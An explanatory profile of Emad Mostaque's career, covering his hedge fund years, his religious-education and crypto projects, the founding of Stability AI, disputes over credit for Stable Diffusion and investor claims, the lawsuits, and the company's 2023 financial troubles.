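# The Career of Emad Mostaque, from Hedge Funds to Stability AI and Intelligent Internet

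## What did Mostaque do before Stability AI?

Emad Mostaque (born 1983) is a British-Bangladeshi businessman and former hedge fund manager who co-founded Stability AI, the London company that paid for and promoted the image generator Stable Diffusion. He studied mathematics and computer science at Oxford, then worked in finance for more than a decade, mostly on emerging markets, while running side projects in religious education and cheap technology. Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022 made him prominent in AI, and investors valued his company at $1 billion that year. He resigned as chief executive in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that investors were pressing management over the company's finances at the time and that senior staff were leaving. He now runs Intelligent Internet, which builds open AI models and plans a cryptocurrency to fund them.

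### Oxford

Mostaque has said he received a bachelor's and a master's degree from Oxford. In June 2023, as part of an investigation into his record, Forbes reported that he held no master's degree and was applying for an "Oxford MA", which the university gives its graduates without further coursework. PetaPixel's *So Many Things Don't Add Up* (2023) presents the magazine's charges alongside Mostaque's answers.

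The dispute is hard to understand without knowing how Oxford awards its Master of Arts. At most British universities the MA is a graduate degree earned by examination, but at Oxford it is a mark of seniority, according to a New College page. Anyone with a BA may apply for it from the 21st term, or seven years, after joining the university. The degree has no subject or class, and the college tells graduates to write "MA" on a CV in place of "BA".

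In his reply, Mostaque conceded more than Forbes had alleged. He wrote that he had missed his graduation ceremony and so did "not technically have a BA or an MA". He had paid £60 to receive the degrees by post and expected them the following month. Nothing in the exchange suggests that he failed to finish his course, and by 2023 he was long past the seven-year mark, so the missing certificates look like a formality. The remaining criticism is that listing a bachelor's and a master's side by side in a biography suggests a period of graduate study, which he did not do.

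### Finance

Few records exist of Mostaque's early finance career. The claim that he worked at Odey Asset Management, a London hedge fund firm, comes only from his own biographies. Zonebourse's *Emad Mostaque*, an entry in a French market database, links him to Pictet Asset Management (the fund arm of a Swiss bank), the broker Religare Capital Markets and Capricorn Fund Managers, but not to Odey. Such databases are often incomplete, so the omission is weak evidence against the Odey job, but it leaves the dates unconfirmed.

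Mostaque's career is better documented from 2014. That September, John-Paul Smith, a strategist known for his gloomy view of emerging markets, left Deutsche Bank to found a research firm, Eclectic Strategy, or Ecstrat. *Deutsche Bank's Bearish EM Specialist John-Paul Smith Founds Firm* (Patterson, 2014) reported that Smith brought in Mostaque, a former colleague. The two probably met at Pictet, where Smith spent years before joining Deutsche Bank in 2010. Ecstrat sold analysis to institutions and individual investors. Smith believed that the best way to predict an economy's future was to study its companies, especially their dealings with the state.

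Mostaque focused on geopolitics there. In a half-hour interview on Real Vision, a financial video service, he discussed religion and economic growth in Africa and the Middle East, new openings in Iran, and the region's banks and oil, according to the listing, *Emad Mostaque* (2015). He also wrote for general readers. In January 2015, the Wall Street Journal published his article on the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram. He wrote about the Islamic State's attacks in *Daesh and the "Islamicisation" of Supremacism*, for a blog of SOAS, a London university.

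In 2016 Mostaque moved from advising investors to managing their money, as co-chief investment officer of Capricorn Fund Managers, a firm with offices in London and South Africa. He stayed until 2018. Capricorn's emerging-market fund was a long-short hedge fund, which buys shares it expects to rise and bets against shares it expects to fall. To bet against a share, the manager borrows it, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares and has sold $60 of borrowed ones. If every share drops by 10%, the fund loses $10 on the shares it owns and makes $6 on its bets, a net loss of $4. In a rising market, the bets reduce its gains. The fund's results therefore depend less on the market's direction, and more on the manager's choice of companies, than those of an ordinary share fund.

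Waite interviewed Mostaque and the portfolio manager David Cunio for Bloomberg's *Capricorn Hedge Funds Boost Bets on South African Firms* in early 2018, when the firm oversaw $441 million. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba made up about 8% of the emerging-market fund, and the firm was betting against physical retailers that it thought could not recover. Cunio gave most of the answers, but Mostaque made the bolder forecasts. He expected Alibaba to reach its target of 30-minute delivery in the vast majority of China's most populated cities. He also called Korean reunification inevitable. He thought the two Koreas would agree within a few years on a hundred-year transition modelled on Hong Kong's, and that Kim Jong Un would get "to put a Disneyland in North Korea".

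According to the same interview, the fund lost 29% in 2016, gained 13% in 2017, and gained 1% in the first twelve weeks of 2018. An investor with $100 in the fund at the start of 2016 would have had $71 a year later and about $80 at the end of 2017. Getting back to $100 would have taken a further gain of about 25%.

The fund had done well before that. According to Opalesque TV, it launched in March 2008 and by the end of 2014 had lost money in only one calendar year, 2011, when it fell 2.9%. It gained 27.4% in 2012 and 9.2% in 2014, and had grown by an average of 11.6% a year since launch. By March 2018, the average Cunio quoted to Waite was 7.9%.

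Mostaque has since claimed an award for 2017. The published returns do not contradict him, since a 13% gain could well win a prize for a single calendar year. But anyone who had invested before the 2016 loss was still well down at the end of 2017. Mostaque joined only during 2016, so part of that year's 29% loss may predate him, and annual figures cannot show how much. He also shared the top investment post, which makes it hard to tell how much blame he deserves for 2016 or credit for 2017. Preqin's *Capricorn Fund Managers*, an entry in a database of investment firms, lists the emerging-market fund as liquidated but gives no date. Capricorn no longer runs hedge fund strategies and instead provides offices, compliance and support to outside managers.

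### Ananas and its token

Throughout these years Mostaque also worked on Ananas, an organisation that aimed to use technology against religious extremism. Both Real Vision and the SOAS blog introduced him as its chief executive. By the time The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, described the project, Zeena Qureshi was chief executive, and the paper credited Mostaque with the idea.

Its first product was the "Living Quran", a digital edition of the Quran with commentary on each verse. A reader could expand a verse to see how different denominations understand it, compare translations, look up research on the text, or search by word and theme. Software would map how the beliefs of different groups relate to one another. Qureshi argued that extremist recruiters do well with isolated people who find a verse without its context, and that a trustworthy reference work would compete for the same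 readers. She hoped it would also reduce Islamophobia, and the team planned to extend the method to other religions and to political ideologies.

Such a work needs contributors, and Ananas proposed to pay them in its own cryptocurrency, Anacoin. Springwise's *Platform tackles extremist views with blockchain technology* explains the scheme. Anacoin ran on Ethereum, a public ledger on which anyone can issue tokens, the tradable units of a project's cryptocurrency. People had to buy some coins before they could add material. They earned more when others verified their comments and sources, or when other members voted that they had behaved supportively. Ananas would create only a limited number of coins, so if demand grew, the price should rise and early contributors would benefit. It sold them through the site Chainstarter at fifty to the dollar.

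The National also describes a rule for cashing in. If the coin had gone up in value, half the proceeds of a sale would go to the Ananas charity and half to the user. Read literally, this means that people who bought coins would profit only if the price more than doubled. Five hundred coins cost $10, so if the price rose by half, they would sell for $15 and the seller would keep $7.50. If "proceeds" meant profit, the seller would keep $12.50. Contributors who had earned their coins instead of buying them would make money under either reading.

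It is unclear how far any of this got. The National described an "upcoming" platform with three full-time staff, some funding from Google, and advisers and volunteers. Springwise described a free app and coins already on sale. Neither reported how many users the platform had or how many coins had been sold. Mostaque was still looking for a backer in early 2020, according to the *Complaint* (2023) in a lawsuit brought against him by Cyrus Hodes, an AI policy adviser and co-founder of Stability AI. Hodes writes that he secured a meeting at the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates, where officials responded favourably to the idea but did not fund it. Intelligent Internet plans to issue a token called Foundation Coin, which, like Anacoin, is based on the principle of giving people tokens for socially useful work.

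### Symmitree and the turn to AI

In 2019 Mostaque founded Symmitree, a startup that aimed to make technology cheaper for people living in poverty, and he worked on it for about a year. Mostaque and Hodes agree that it failed but disagree about why. According to a July 2024 account in The Times, Hodes blamed Mostaque's negligence, ineptitude and corruption, while Mostaque said the company's partners had not done their share of the work. Neither is a disinterested witness, since Hodes was by then suing Mostaque over a separate matter and Mostaque had his reputation to protect. The cause remains unclear without evidence from the partners.

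Mostaque's stated reason for turning to AI is autism research. According to *Emad Mostaque*, an entry in the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki, he began to explore how AI could analyse existing autism studies and find patterns in them. In February 2019 he met Hodes at the World Government Summit, a conference in Dubai that Hodes had helped to organise, and introduced himself as a successful former fund manager who wanted to learn about AI. Hodes says that Mostaque had no meaningful professional experience of AI, except perhaps as a tool of finance, and that he taught Mostaque about the field and obtained invitations for him, including one to speak at Davos in January 2020.

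### CAIAC

Stability AI grew out of these conversations. Fortune dates its founding to 2019; Hodes says that the two men conceived it in late 2019 or early 2020 and incorporated it in Delaware that October. The founders first proposed using AI to steady the world oil market, not to generate images, but Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund turned the idea down. The pandemic then led them to a larger project, Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19, or CAIAC (pronounced "kayak").

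In early 2020, governments faced thousands of new studies, many of them redundant or contradictory, and CAIAC's founders wanted to turn this research into something policymakers could use. *Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19*, the team's post on the OECD's AI website, describes the method. For each policy question, the team would interview experts, transcribe the interviews, and use software to identify the people, organisations and concepts they mentioned. It would also add any datasets or papers the experts recommended. The team started with interviews rather than journals because researchers seldom publish negative results but will talk about them. Links between items would form a network, which AI tools would search for gaps in knowledge. Policymakers could then explore the network, query it or generate a report. The first three topics were contact tracing, false information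 about the virus, and help for marginalised groups.

VentureBeat (2020) reported that the alliance was launched on 9 July 2020 by UNESCO, The Future Society (a think tank that Hodes had helped to found), the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. It listed Stability.ai among the companies working with them. Those members later became a source of trouble for Mostaque. In 2023 Forbes reported that he had named UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank as partners when pitching to investors. Forbes asked all four, and the table shows their answers, as PetaPixel relayed them, and the part each had in CAIAC.

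| Organisation | Connection with CAIAC | Answer to Forbes in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | Partner at the launch | No association beyond a COVID-19 data initiative |
| World Bank | Adviser | No record of a partnership with Stability AI |
| WHO | Client | No record of a partnership with Stability AI |
| OECD | Published the team's post; the team hoped to work with it later | No record of a partnership with Stability AI |

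The roles of UNESCO, the World Bank and the WHO come from Stanford HAI's *Connecting Policymakers to COVID-19 Data, Research, and Insights* (2020), which does not mention Stability AI. Other documents from the time support a real but looser connection. Stanford HAI also advertised a launch event with speakers from all three organizations. According to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *New Global Alliance Takes On Complex COVID-19 Data*, UNESCO supported the alliance, which still hoped to assemble an advisory group of UN experts.

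Mostaque says he worked with these organisations through CAIAC, although PetaPixel, writing the day after the Forbes article appeared, found that his reply did not address the point. The record partly supports him. He did not invent the contacts, but they belonged to an alliance in which his company was one participant. UNESCO said its association with the company was well in the past by the time of Stable Diffusion. An investor who read "partner" in a pitch would have expected a more direct and current relationship. The claim is weakest for the OECD, whose visible involvement was hosting a blog post.

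What CAIAC delivered is also disputed. At the launch, its founders promised a minimal working platform within six to eight weeks, and Hodes told VentureBeat that UN partners would see it in September. Some kind of site existed that July. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 things to know about this private coronavirus data website*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, described it as password-protected and closed to the public. The team's post on the OECD site reports that researchers had made 13,865 annotations on material from 530 web addresses and 146 PDF files. The post calls CAIAC "up and running", but it also says the team was still completing the platform and describes a first functional prototype as a future stage of development.

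According to Hodes's complaint, in 2021 Mostaque was responsible for technology and operations, while Hodes handled fundraising and diplomacy and brought in about $500,000. The Future Society began to protest about missing work in April, and on 20 May it wrote to Mostaque of a "delivery crisis". Stanford HAI also complained. Hodes alleges that Mostaque missed daily meetings, went silent for days or weeks, and blamed outside causes or denied that anything had gone wrong. In mid-July, according to the complaint, Mostaque handed over what he presented as the finished project, without a functioning website.

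These are allegations by Hodes, who was seeking damages and had reason to blame Mostaque for the failure, since he had promoted the project and its timetable to governments and the press. The Future Society was not neutral either, because Hodes had helped found it. Still, the complaint quotes dated emails that a court could check, and the team's own optimistic post never described a finished product that the public could use. The work had been due in November 2020, and by Hodes's account, The Future Society ended its agreement with Stability AI on 28 July 2021 for "repeated failure to deliver".

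## What part did Mostaque and Stability AI play in Stable Diffusion?

Stability AI lost the CAIAC work in July 2021. That December, a university group in Germany published the research behind Stable Diffusion, in which the company had no part. The following year, Mostaque provided the computers on which the researchers trained a much stronger version, then promoted the result and used it to raise $101 million.

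### Founding

Sources disagree on whether Stability AI dates from 2019 or 2020, probably because its founders registered it twice. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Smith, 2025), a High Court judgment on a copyright claim against the company, gives its registration date in England and Wales as 4 November 2019, almost a year before the Delaware incorporation that Hodes describes. The English date suggests that the two men had the idea at the early end of the range Hodes gives. Hodes sold the last of his shares in May 2022, three months before Stable Diffusion came out.

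### How the model works

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Researchers train such a model by adding random noise to captioned images and having a neural network learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion, which does this on a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end. A colour image 512 pixels square takes 786,432 numbers to describe, while the compressed version takes 16,384. Each step therefore needs much less compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

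The network's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that control how it responds to an input. Stable Diffusion has open weights, meaning its makers published those numbers, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. This mattered to ordinary users because the compression let the model run on a home computer. According to the launch announcement, it needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer had, and produced an image in a few seconds.

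### Who built it

Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, came from CompVis, a computer vision group under Professor Björn Ommer that had moved from Heidelberg University to LMU Munich. Robin Rombach, a member of the group, and Patrick Esser of the AI company Runway worked on the paper that introduced it, which was published on 20 December 2021. CompVis released its code and a trained model the next day, and an improved model in April 2022. Both sides in the court case accepted that Stability was not responsible for that model. Stability's own technical expert testified that the architecture of the first Stable Diffusion came from the paper and the published code.

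Stability supplied the compute. Mostaque agreed with Rombach to give him and a colleague online access to a cluster of processors that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, provided to Stability. The training data came from LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg to which Stability had also donated hosting. The researchers trained on parts of LAION's new dataset, which listed the web addresses and captions of 5.85 billion images, compared with about 400 million in the dataset used for CompVis's earlier model. On LMU's website that September, Ommer credited the extra computing power and training examples with turning his group's model into "one of the most powerful image synthesis algorithms".

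Stability's role beyond funding is less clear. Chat messages from May and June 2022 show Mostaque and his staff discussing the model's development with Rombach, Esser and others. The launch announcement also credited insights from Katherine Crowson, Stability's lead generative AI developer. Smith found that the company was involved in the development, but that the evidence did not establish the extent of any direct involvement. She had only documents to rely on because Mostaque did not testify.

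Stability's incentives had also changed. In court it had reason to play down its role, because only a model's publisher is directly liable for publishing it. In the summer of 2022, Mostaque needed money and had reason to emphasize the company's role. That June he asked an investment firm, Chaotic Capital, to support "our cutting edge open image model", and he told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". Smith plausibly read this as the way collaborators talk, but an investor could as easily have taken "our" to mean that Stability owned the model.

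When Stable Diffusion came out on 22 August 2022, its code and weights appeared on CompVis's pages, rather than Stability AI's, at GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. The licence named the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors". Stability linked to those pages and offered the model through its commercial website, DreamStudio. The judge held that Stability bore no direct liability for the CompVis release. Rombach joined Stability as head of research that autumn, and in November the company published version 2.0, which it had trained from scratch, on its own pages.

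### The dispute over credit

The Forbes investigation made Ommer's complaint widely known in June 2023. He said that Stability, as far as he knew, "did not even know about this thing when we created it" and had "jumped on this wagon only later on". He added that a company with a huge press department could "rebrand history" in its own interest. According to PetaPixel's summary of the article, Mostaque had issued press releases that did not mention the model's origins, and the original developers felt that he had misled the public. Mostaque replied that the company had repeatedly described itself as "a collaborator in the development of the first release", alongside the LMU group and Runway.

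Documents from the launch support Mostaque, because they show that Stability credited the researchers at the start, even if some later press releases left them out. In its announcement of 10 August 2022, Stability said that Esser and Rombach had led the work, named Runway and the LMU group, and traced the model to their earlier research. It also thanked LAION and EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. Two days earlier, a LAION researcher had asked in a group chat whether the launch would present the model as a joint effort, and nobody objected. In September, Mostaque told The Verge that the model "is being released by a research institute".

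Ommer still had grounds for annoyance. The announcement credited his group but didn't name him when it said who led the work, although Stability did name him as the group's head when it launched version 2.0. Other people in the field had objected before Forbes did. Soon after the funding round, The Information reported that Mostaque had angered other AI startups by how he described his company's role in a prominent image model. Part of the quarrel comes from the name. Ommer's remarks are accurate about latent diffusion, which his group invented and published without Stability. They are less fair as a description of Stable Diffusion, which the group trained on Stability's computers and which Ommer himself had praised in those terms.

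### Amazon and Midjourney

Forbes also accused Mostaque of exaggerating two business relationships, including one with AWS. He had spoken of an 80% discount, but a Stability spokesperson told the magazine that the company had no special deal. Three former employees said AWS had threatened to cut off access to its processors over unpaid bills worth millions.

Mostaque replied that the two companies had a "strategic business alliance" and that AWS had built a rare dedicated cluster to Stability's requirements, completed in August 2022. He wrote that "some payment timing issues" had come up as the company grew, all resolved by August. The cluster did exist, and the researchers trained Stable Diffusion on it. But Mostaque does not defend the 80% figure in the reply as PetaPixel quotes it, and his own company's spokesperson undercut it. His date for settling the bills is also doubtful. *Inside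 the $1 billion love affair*, a Fortune investigation (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024), quotes a former employee who remembered the backlog lasting until new investors arrived, and their deal closed on 19 September.

The other claim was about Midjourney, a rival image generator. According to Forbes, Mostaque's pitch decks included it in Stability's "ecosystem", and he claimed in them that Stability had "co-created" it and "organized" its community of users. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said that Mostaque had made a "very small" financial donation and nothing more. Mostaque replied that the companies had discussed creating Midjourney and other products together in the summer of 2022, before Stability decided to build its own, and that he had always listed Midjourney as an independent organisation in his decks. Both men could be right about the talks and the donation, but such talks would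 not make Stability a co-creator of Midjourney, so the claim was false if the decks included it.

### The 2022 funding round

Before the launch, Mostaque was raising money from family, friends and, in a former employee's words, "anybody who would listen to him". Small investors had valued the company at $100 million. After the model was released to researchers in August, more than a thousand people joined its channel on the chat service Discord within three days.

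About ten days after that first release, Malachi Price of Coatue, a New York hedge fund that also backs startups, emailed Mostaque to introduce himself. Price wrote that he was surprised how few companies building large AI models were truly open. Mostaque's pitch deck described Stability as the "only competitor" to models such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and he was also meeting Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and other well-known firms. Within ten days of the email, Mostaque had a term sheet, which sets out an investor's proposed terms. He got on well with the Coatue partner David Cahn and liked the firm's interest in the wider economy.

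In September Coatue agreed to invest $50 million at a valuation of $500 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners, a Silicon Valley firm, joined as co-leader, and the deal closed at a total of $101 million and a valuation of $1 billion. A typical startup at this stage is worth about $12 million. The Information reported that the money came in three successive deals over two months, with only the latest at up to $1 billion, so some of the investors probably bought in at a lower valuation. At $500 million, a $50 million investment buys about a tenth of the company, twice the share it buys at $1 billion.

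Mathews and Garfinkle report that the investors had more than a month to examine Stability before they paid. They reviewed its revenue figures, spoke to customers, read the Amazon contract, ran a background check on Mostaque and had their own data scientists reproduce the company's numbers. Anyone who read the contract would have known whether the 80% discount existed. They could find out even more easily who had built the model, because the announcement and the licence were both public. The company was harder to value, because it did not own the model that had made it famous, and anyone could download that model for free. Stability did have the computers, the publicity, a growing number of users and, soon, Rombach.

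Stability announced the round on 17 October with a party at the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Coatue paid for part of the party, according to two former employees, and the guests included Google co-founder Sergey Brin. A screen showed an AI-generated Mostaque riding a unicorn through space, a reference to the industry's word for a startup worth $1 billion. "Is Stability hype or real?" Mostaque asked the crowd. By then DreamStudio had passed 1.5 million users, and the company counted more than 200,000 downloads of the open model. Mostaque was soon telling investors he wanted another $1 billion, two people told The Information, although he told the publication he was "not raising". A year after the party, Coatue was calling for him to resign.

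### The case for open release

Mostaque's main argument for open models was access. At the launch he predicted that they would "enable billions to be more creative, happy and communicative", and he sold the company to investors as the open alternative to OpenAI, which kept its models on its own servers. Stability AI expanded on the argument in *Implications of AI for the Creative Process*, a paper it submitted to the US House of Representatives in May 2023. There it argued that developers can freely build new applications with an open model and adapt it to their needs, and that AI makes existing artists more productive and lets people without training or money create things they otherwise could not.

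Model size also matters, because an open model is of little use to someone who cannot afford to run it. The paper cites StableLM, Stability's family of language models, as evidence that small models can be useful. The first two had three billion and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. The company called their performance "surprisingly high" but gave no test scores. Its other evidence was that developers had taken up Stable Diffusion faster than any recent open software project "by some measures", which shows demand for the model more than benefit from it. Stability also had a commercial interest, since a free model brought customers to its paid services.

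The main objection to releasing a model openly is that nobody can take it back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a harmful request, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can remove any filter and train the model further on any images they like. Representative Anna Eshoo of California warned of misuse in a letter to the White House in September 2022, a month after the release.

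The people behind the launch had anticipated misuse. On 8 August 2022 Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, warned in a group chat with Mostaque and others that someone might take the open model without its safeguards and "generate horrible things". Worried about reputations, he suggested releasing the academic model under another name so that the public would not blame Stability's filtered service. CompVis advised on its page against using the weights in products without further safety measures. According to the first version's documentation, the training data contained adult material. At the Getty trial, Stability's side asserted that LAION's dataset had originally included child sexual abuse material, which a later edition removed.

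In the same month as the House submission, Mostaque acknowledged that in the worst case AI "basically controls humanity" (Mollman, 2023). On everyday misuse, his company said that users decide what to make and how to use it. The licence prohibited unlawful, exploitative or misleading uses, and Stability was adding labels to images from its hosted services so that others could recognise them as AI-made.

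These measures do little about the objection. A licence will not stop someone who intends to break the law, and labels on the hosted services do not reach a copy running on someone's own computer. Filtering the training data is more promising, because a model trained on few sexual images should be worse at producing them, whoever runs it. Stability did this for version 2.0, though it claimed only to "partially mitigate" the problem, and users could retrain that model or keep the old one. Access also had real benefits, and a hosted service would have given fewer people the freedom to experiment. But the company had no way to undo a harmful use of the open version, and it proposed none in its paper to the House.

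### The Getty lawsuits

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability in London in January 2023 over the use of its pictures in training. It dropped its central claim during the trial because it lacked evidence that any training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. Smith, the judge, rejected this in November 2025 because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. She found for Getty only on a few images in which early versions of the model had reproduced its watermarks. In December 2025 Getty won permission to appeal on copyright, while Stability was refused permission to challenge the trade mark findings, according to Popple and Acton (2026) of the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Court of Appeal hearing was expected in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t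 address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The American case deals with the training itself. Getty first sued in Delaware, then withdrew and filed again in northern California, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. It alleges that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs. On 23 April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those for copyright and trade mark infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence to the other.

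## Why did Mostaque leave Stability AI in March 2024?

The investors who backed Stability in September 2022 began to worry within months about how Mostaque ran the company and how quickly it spent money. In October 2023, Coatue asked him to resign. He had enough votes to ignore the request and stayed for another five months.

### Early doubts

By late 2022 Stability had about 100 staff, many of them working remotely. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that there was "literally no structure in place", and that people in the London office might work on a marketing strategy one day and something unrelated the next. Dan Jeffries, an early adviser who was briefly an executive, said the company only ever followed Mostaque's strategy. Mostaque replied that it would have been "weird" for such a young technology company to have a defined business strategy. For a time in December 2022, staff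 could not find him while investors were asking to speak to him. He said he takes a few days "off the grid" each quarter.

David Cahn, the Coatue partner who had got on well with Mostaque, stepped in to help with daily operations and prepare for more fundraising. Cahn left for another firm at the end of January 2023, and Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability's board, became the main contact. Viswanath had publicly praised Mostaque's vision less than four months earlier, but by the end of that January he had told the company that it should hire a new chief executive, according to one person familiar with the matter. Mathews and Garfinkle could not establish why he changed his mind. Coatue still kept helping Stability recruit and promote itself until June.

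Investors asked Mostaque to raise more money. Bloomberg reported that he sought a valuation of about $4 billion, four times Stability's valuation the previous autumn, though he disputes that a valuation was formally discussed. Stability met the investment firms Altimeter, Redpoint and Maverick, and the computer maker Dell showed interest for a while, but nobody agreed to lead a round. A former employee said that Mostaque kept promising a "data room", the confidential documents investors study before a deal, but never produced it. Mostaque said that existing and strategic investors who asked for access received it, and that others did not because no formal process had begun.

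Talks with larger technology companies also failed. *Instability at Stability AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Nvidia and Google among the companies Mostaque approached in 2023 and attributes the failure partly to questions about Stability's finances. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly asked hard questions, and the talks soon ended.

### The Forbes investigation

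Forbes published its investigation of Mostaque in June 2023. The magazine disputed his degree and hedge fund record and alleged that he had misled potential investors about Stability's partnerships. He denied the allegations in a blog post.

Mostaque's relations with investors changed almost immediately after the article. One investor told Mathews and Garfinkle that Mostaque became distant and that the two "started to speak less". Other investors pulled away from him. When Kate Clark of The Information asked how Stability's backers had arrived at their valuation, one repeatedly told her it was only a "minority investor" without a board seat. The article probably embarrassed the investors more than it informed them, because they could have checked several of the disputed claims before investing.

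Shortly before publication, Zehra Qureshi, Mostaque's wife and the company's head of communications, gave up her board seat to Scott Trowbridge, an early employee. A former employee said that the board "absolutely" played a part in her resignation, which Mostaque denies.

### The Hodes lawsuit

On 13 July 2023 Cyrus Hodes, Stability's other co-founder, sued Mostaque and the company in a federal court in California. Hodes had sold Mostaque his 15% stake for $100, with 800,000 shares going for $80 in October 2021 and the remaining 200,000 for $20 in May 2022. At the company's $1 billion valuation in autumn 2022, a 15% stake would have been worth $150 million before dilution, the reduction in each owner's share when a company issues new shares to investors.

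Hodes alleges that Mostaque tricked him into thinking the company was nearly worthless. Three days before the first sale, Mostaque told him that Stability was shifting entirely to work on climate change. In the email proposing the second sale, Mostaque wrote that the company was focusing on EleutherAI, the volunteer research group. According to the complaint, he mentioned neither the image generator nor his talks with investors, although as the controlling shareholder he had a duty to disclose both. Hodes wants the court to cancel the sales or award him the fair value of the shares.

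A Stability AI spokesperson called Hodes's suit "without merit" (Mollman, 2023, *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100*). In October 2023, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Hodes had "a clear case of seller's remorse" (Law360, 2023, *Hodes v. Mostaque et al*).

Hodes has a weaker case on the October 2021 sale, which covers four-fifths of the shares. By his own account, he had asked to leave that July because he was worried about his reputation after CAIAC, the COVID-19 project, failed, and about Mostaque's alleged personal use of company money. The $100 was what he had originally paid for the shares. He argues that Mostaque was already secretly building Stable Diffusion, and cites AI-generated pictures Mostaque posted on Twitter that autumn. But those pictures were public, and the university group did not publish the method behind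 Stable Diffusion until December. Mostaque may have been planning an image business by then, but he was not hiding the model that later made the company valuable.

The May 2022 sale looks worse for Mostaque. Hodes sold 3% of the company, a stake worth about $30 million at the later valuation. Stability's staff were discussing the model with its developers that month, and Mostaque was pitching it to an investment firm in June. Jim O'Shaughnessy, an early investor, has said he began examining the company in April. If Hodes knew none of this, he lacked information that would have mattered to almost any seller.

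Tayab Waseem had claimed a stake in Stability before Hodes did. Waseem, a computational biologist who said he had been the company's chief scientific officer, sued for a promised 10% but withdrew the case the day he filed it, according to Vice.

By early 2024 Hodes was pursuing his claims in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. The defendants argued that he had his own reasons for selling and now wanted a windfall, according to Mealey's *Propriety Of $100 Stability AI Stock Sale At Issue In Delaware Briefing* (2024). The case was still open in June 2026, when a judge protected four of five text exchanges between two spouses who had both worked at an AI company and ordered the release of the fifth, which was mostly about frustrations at work, according to Mealey's *Spousal Privilege Protects Some Texts In $100 Stability AI Shares Sale Case* (2026). There is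 no known final judgment or settlement.

### Why the money ran short

Two sets of figures describe Stability's finances in 2023. Bergen and Metz (2023), in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers*, drew theirs from people familiar with the company and a post that Mostaque later deleted. The other set comes from internal documents that Forbes obtained, as summarised in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*. The only figure for total debts is a rough one in AIM Research's *Stability AI Fights Back from Collapse to Dominate Generative AI Again*, which is weaker evidence.

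| Date | Revenue | Costs | Cash or debts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1.2 million for the month | – | – | Bergen and Metz |
| October 2023 | "A fraction" of costs | About $8 million a month | – | Bergen and Metz |
| October 2023, forecast for the year | $11 million | $153 million, of which $99 million for compute and $54 million for staff | Under $4 million in cash | The Decoder |
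| November 2023 | $3 million expected for the month | – | – | Bergen and Metz |
| February 2024, forecast | $5.4 million | $8 million | – | The Decoder |
| Early 2024 | – | – | About $100 million in debts | AIM Research |

Under the October forecast, Stability would spend $153 million a year, or about $14 for every dollar it earned. Compute alone would cost nine times its revenue. Total spending would be nearly $13 million a month, well above the $8 million Bergen and Metz report. Unpaid bills may explain the gap, since Stability often paid its cloud providers late. To make up for missing revenue, it also considered renting out some of the processors it had leased.

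The business model made these bills hard to cover. Stability paid for the research and training, then gave the weights away, so it could not charge for every use as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can. Users had downloaded its models more than 150 million times by March 2024, but the downloads themselves brought in no money. The company had to make money from paid extras, such as the DreamStudio website, access for software developers, and custom versions for large customers. It faced much richer rivals in these markets. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, notes that such rivals can run their services at a loss to win customers, which pushes down the price Stability can charge. Negotiations with Samsung, Snap, Canva and the government of Singapore all ended without a deal.

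According to Hodes's complaint, Mostaque said that training Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, which is less than 1% of Stability's 2023 compute bill. But Stability went on to develop language, audio, video and 3D models without a partner like Microsoft, which was paying for much of OpenAI's computing. Mostaque defended the spending by pointing out that OpenAI had had seven years and more than a billion dollars, and that other AI companies had spent far more for a fraction of the revenue. He also admitted that Stability did not focus on revenue until late 2023. Around then it began charging businesses for its most advanced models, according to Nicol-Schwarz, a reporter for the technology news site Sifted.

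If the February 2024 forecast covers a single month, as the size of the costs suggests, the gap between income and spending was narrowing by then. The company was still losing money, and it also had old bills to pay.

### The investors' break with Mostaque

As the cash ran down in 2023, Lightspeed told Stability's leaders that it was surprised by the company's position and that some recent figures did not match earlier discussions. Mathews and Garfinkle saw documents recording the complaint, so it is better supported than the anonymous recollections elsewhere in their account. That autumn Gaurav Gupta, a Lightspeed partner, gave up his role as a board observer. Bloomberg attributed his departure to differences over the company's direction.

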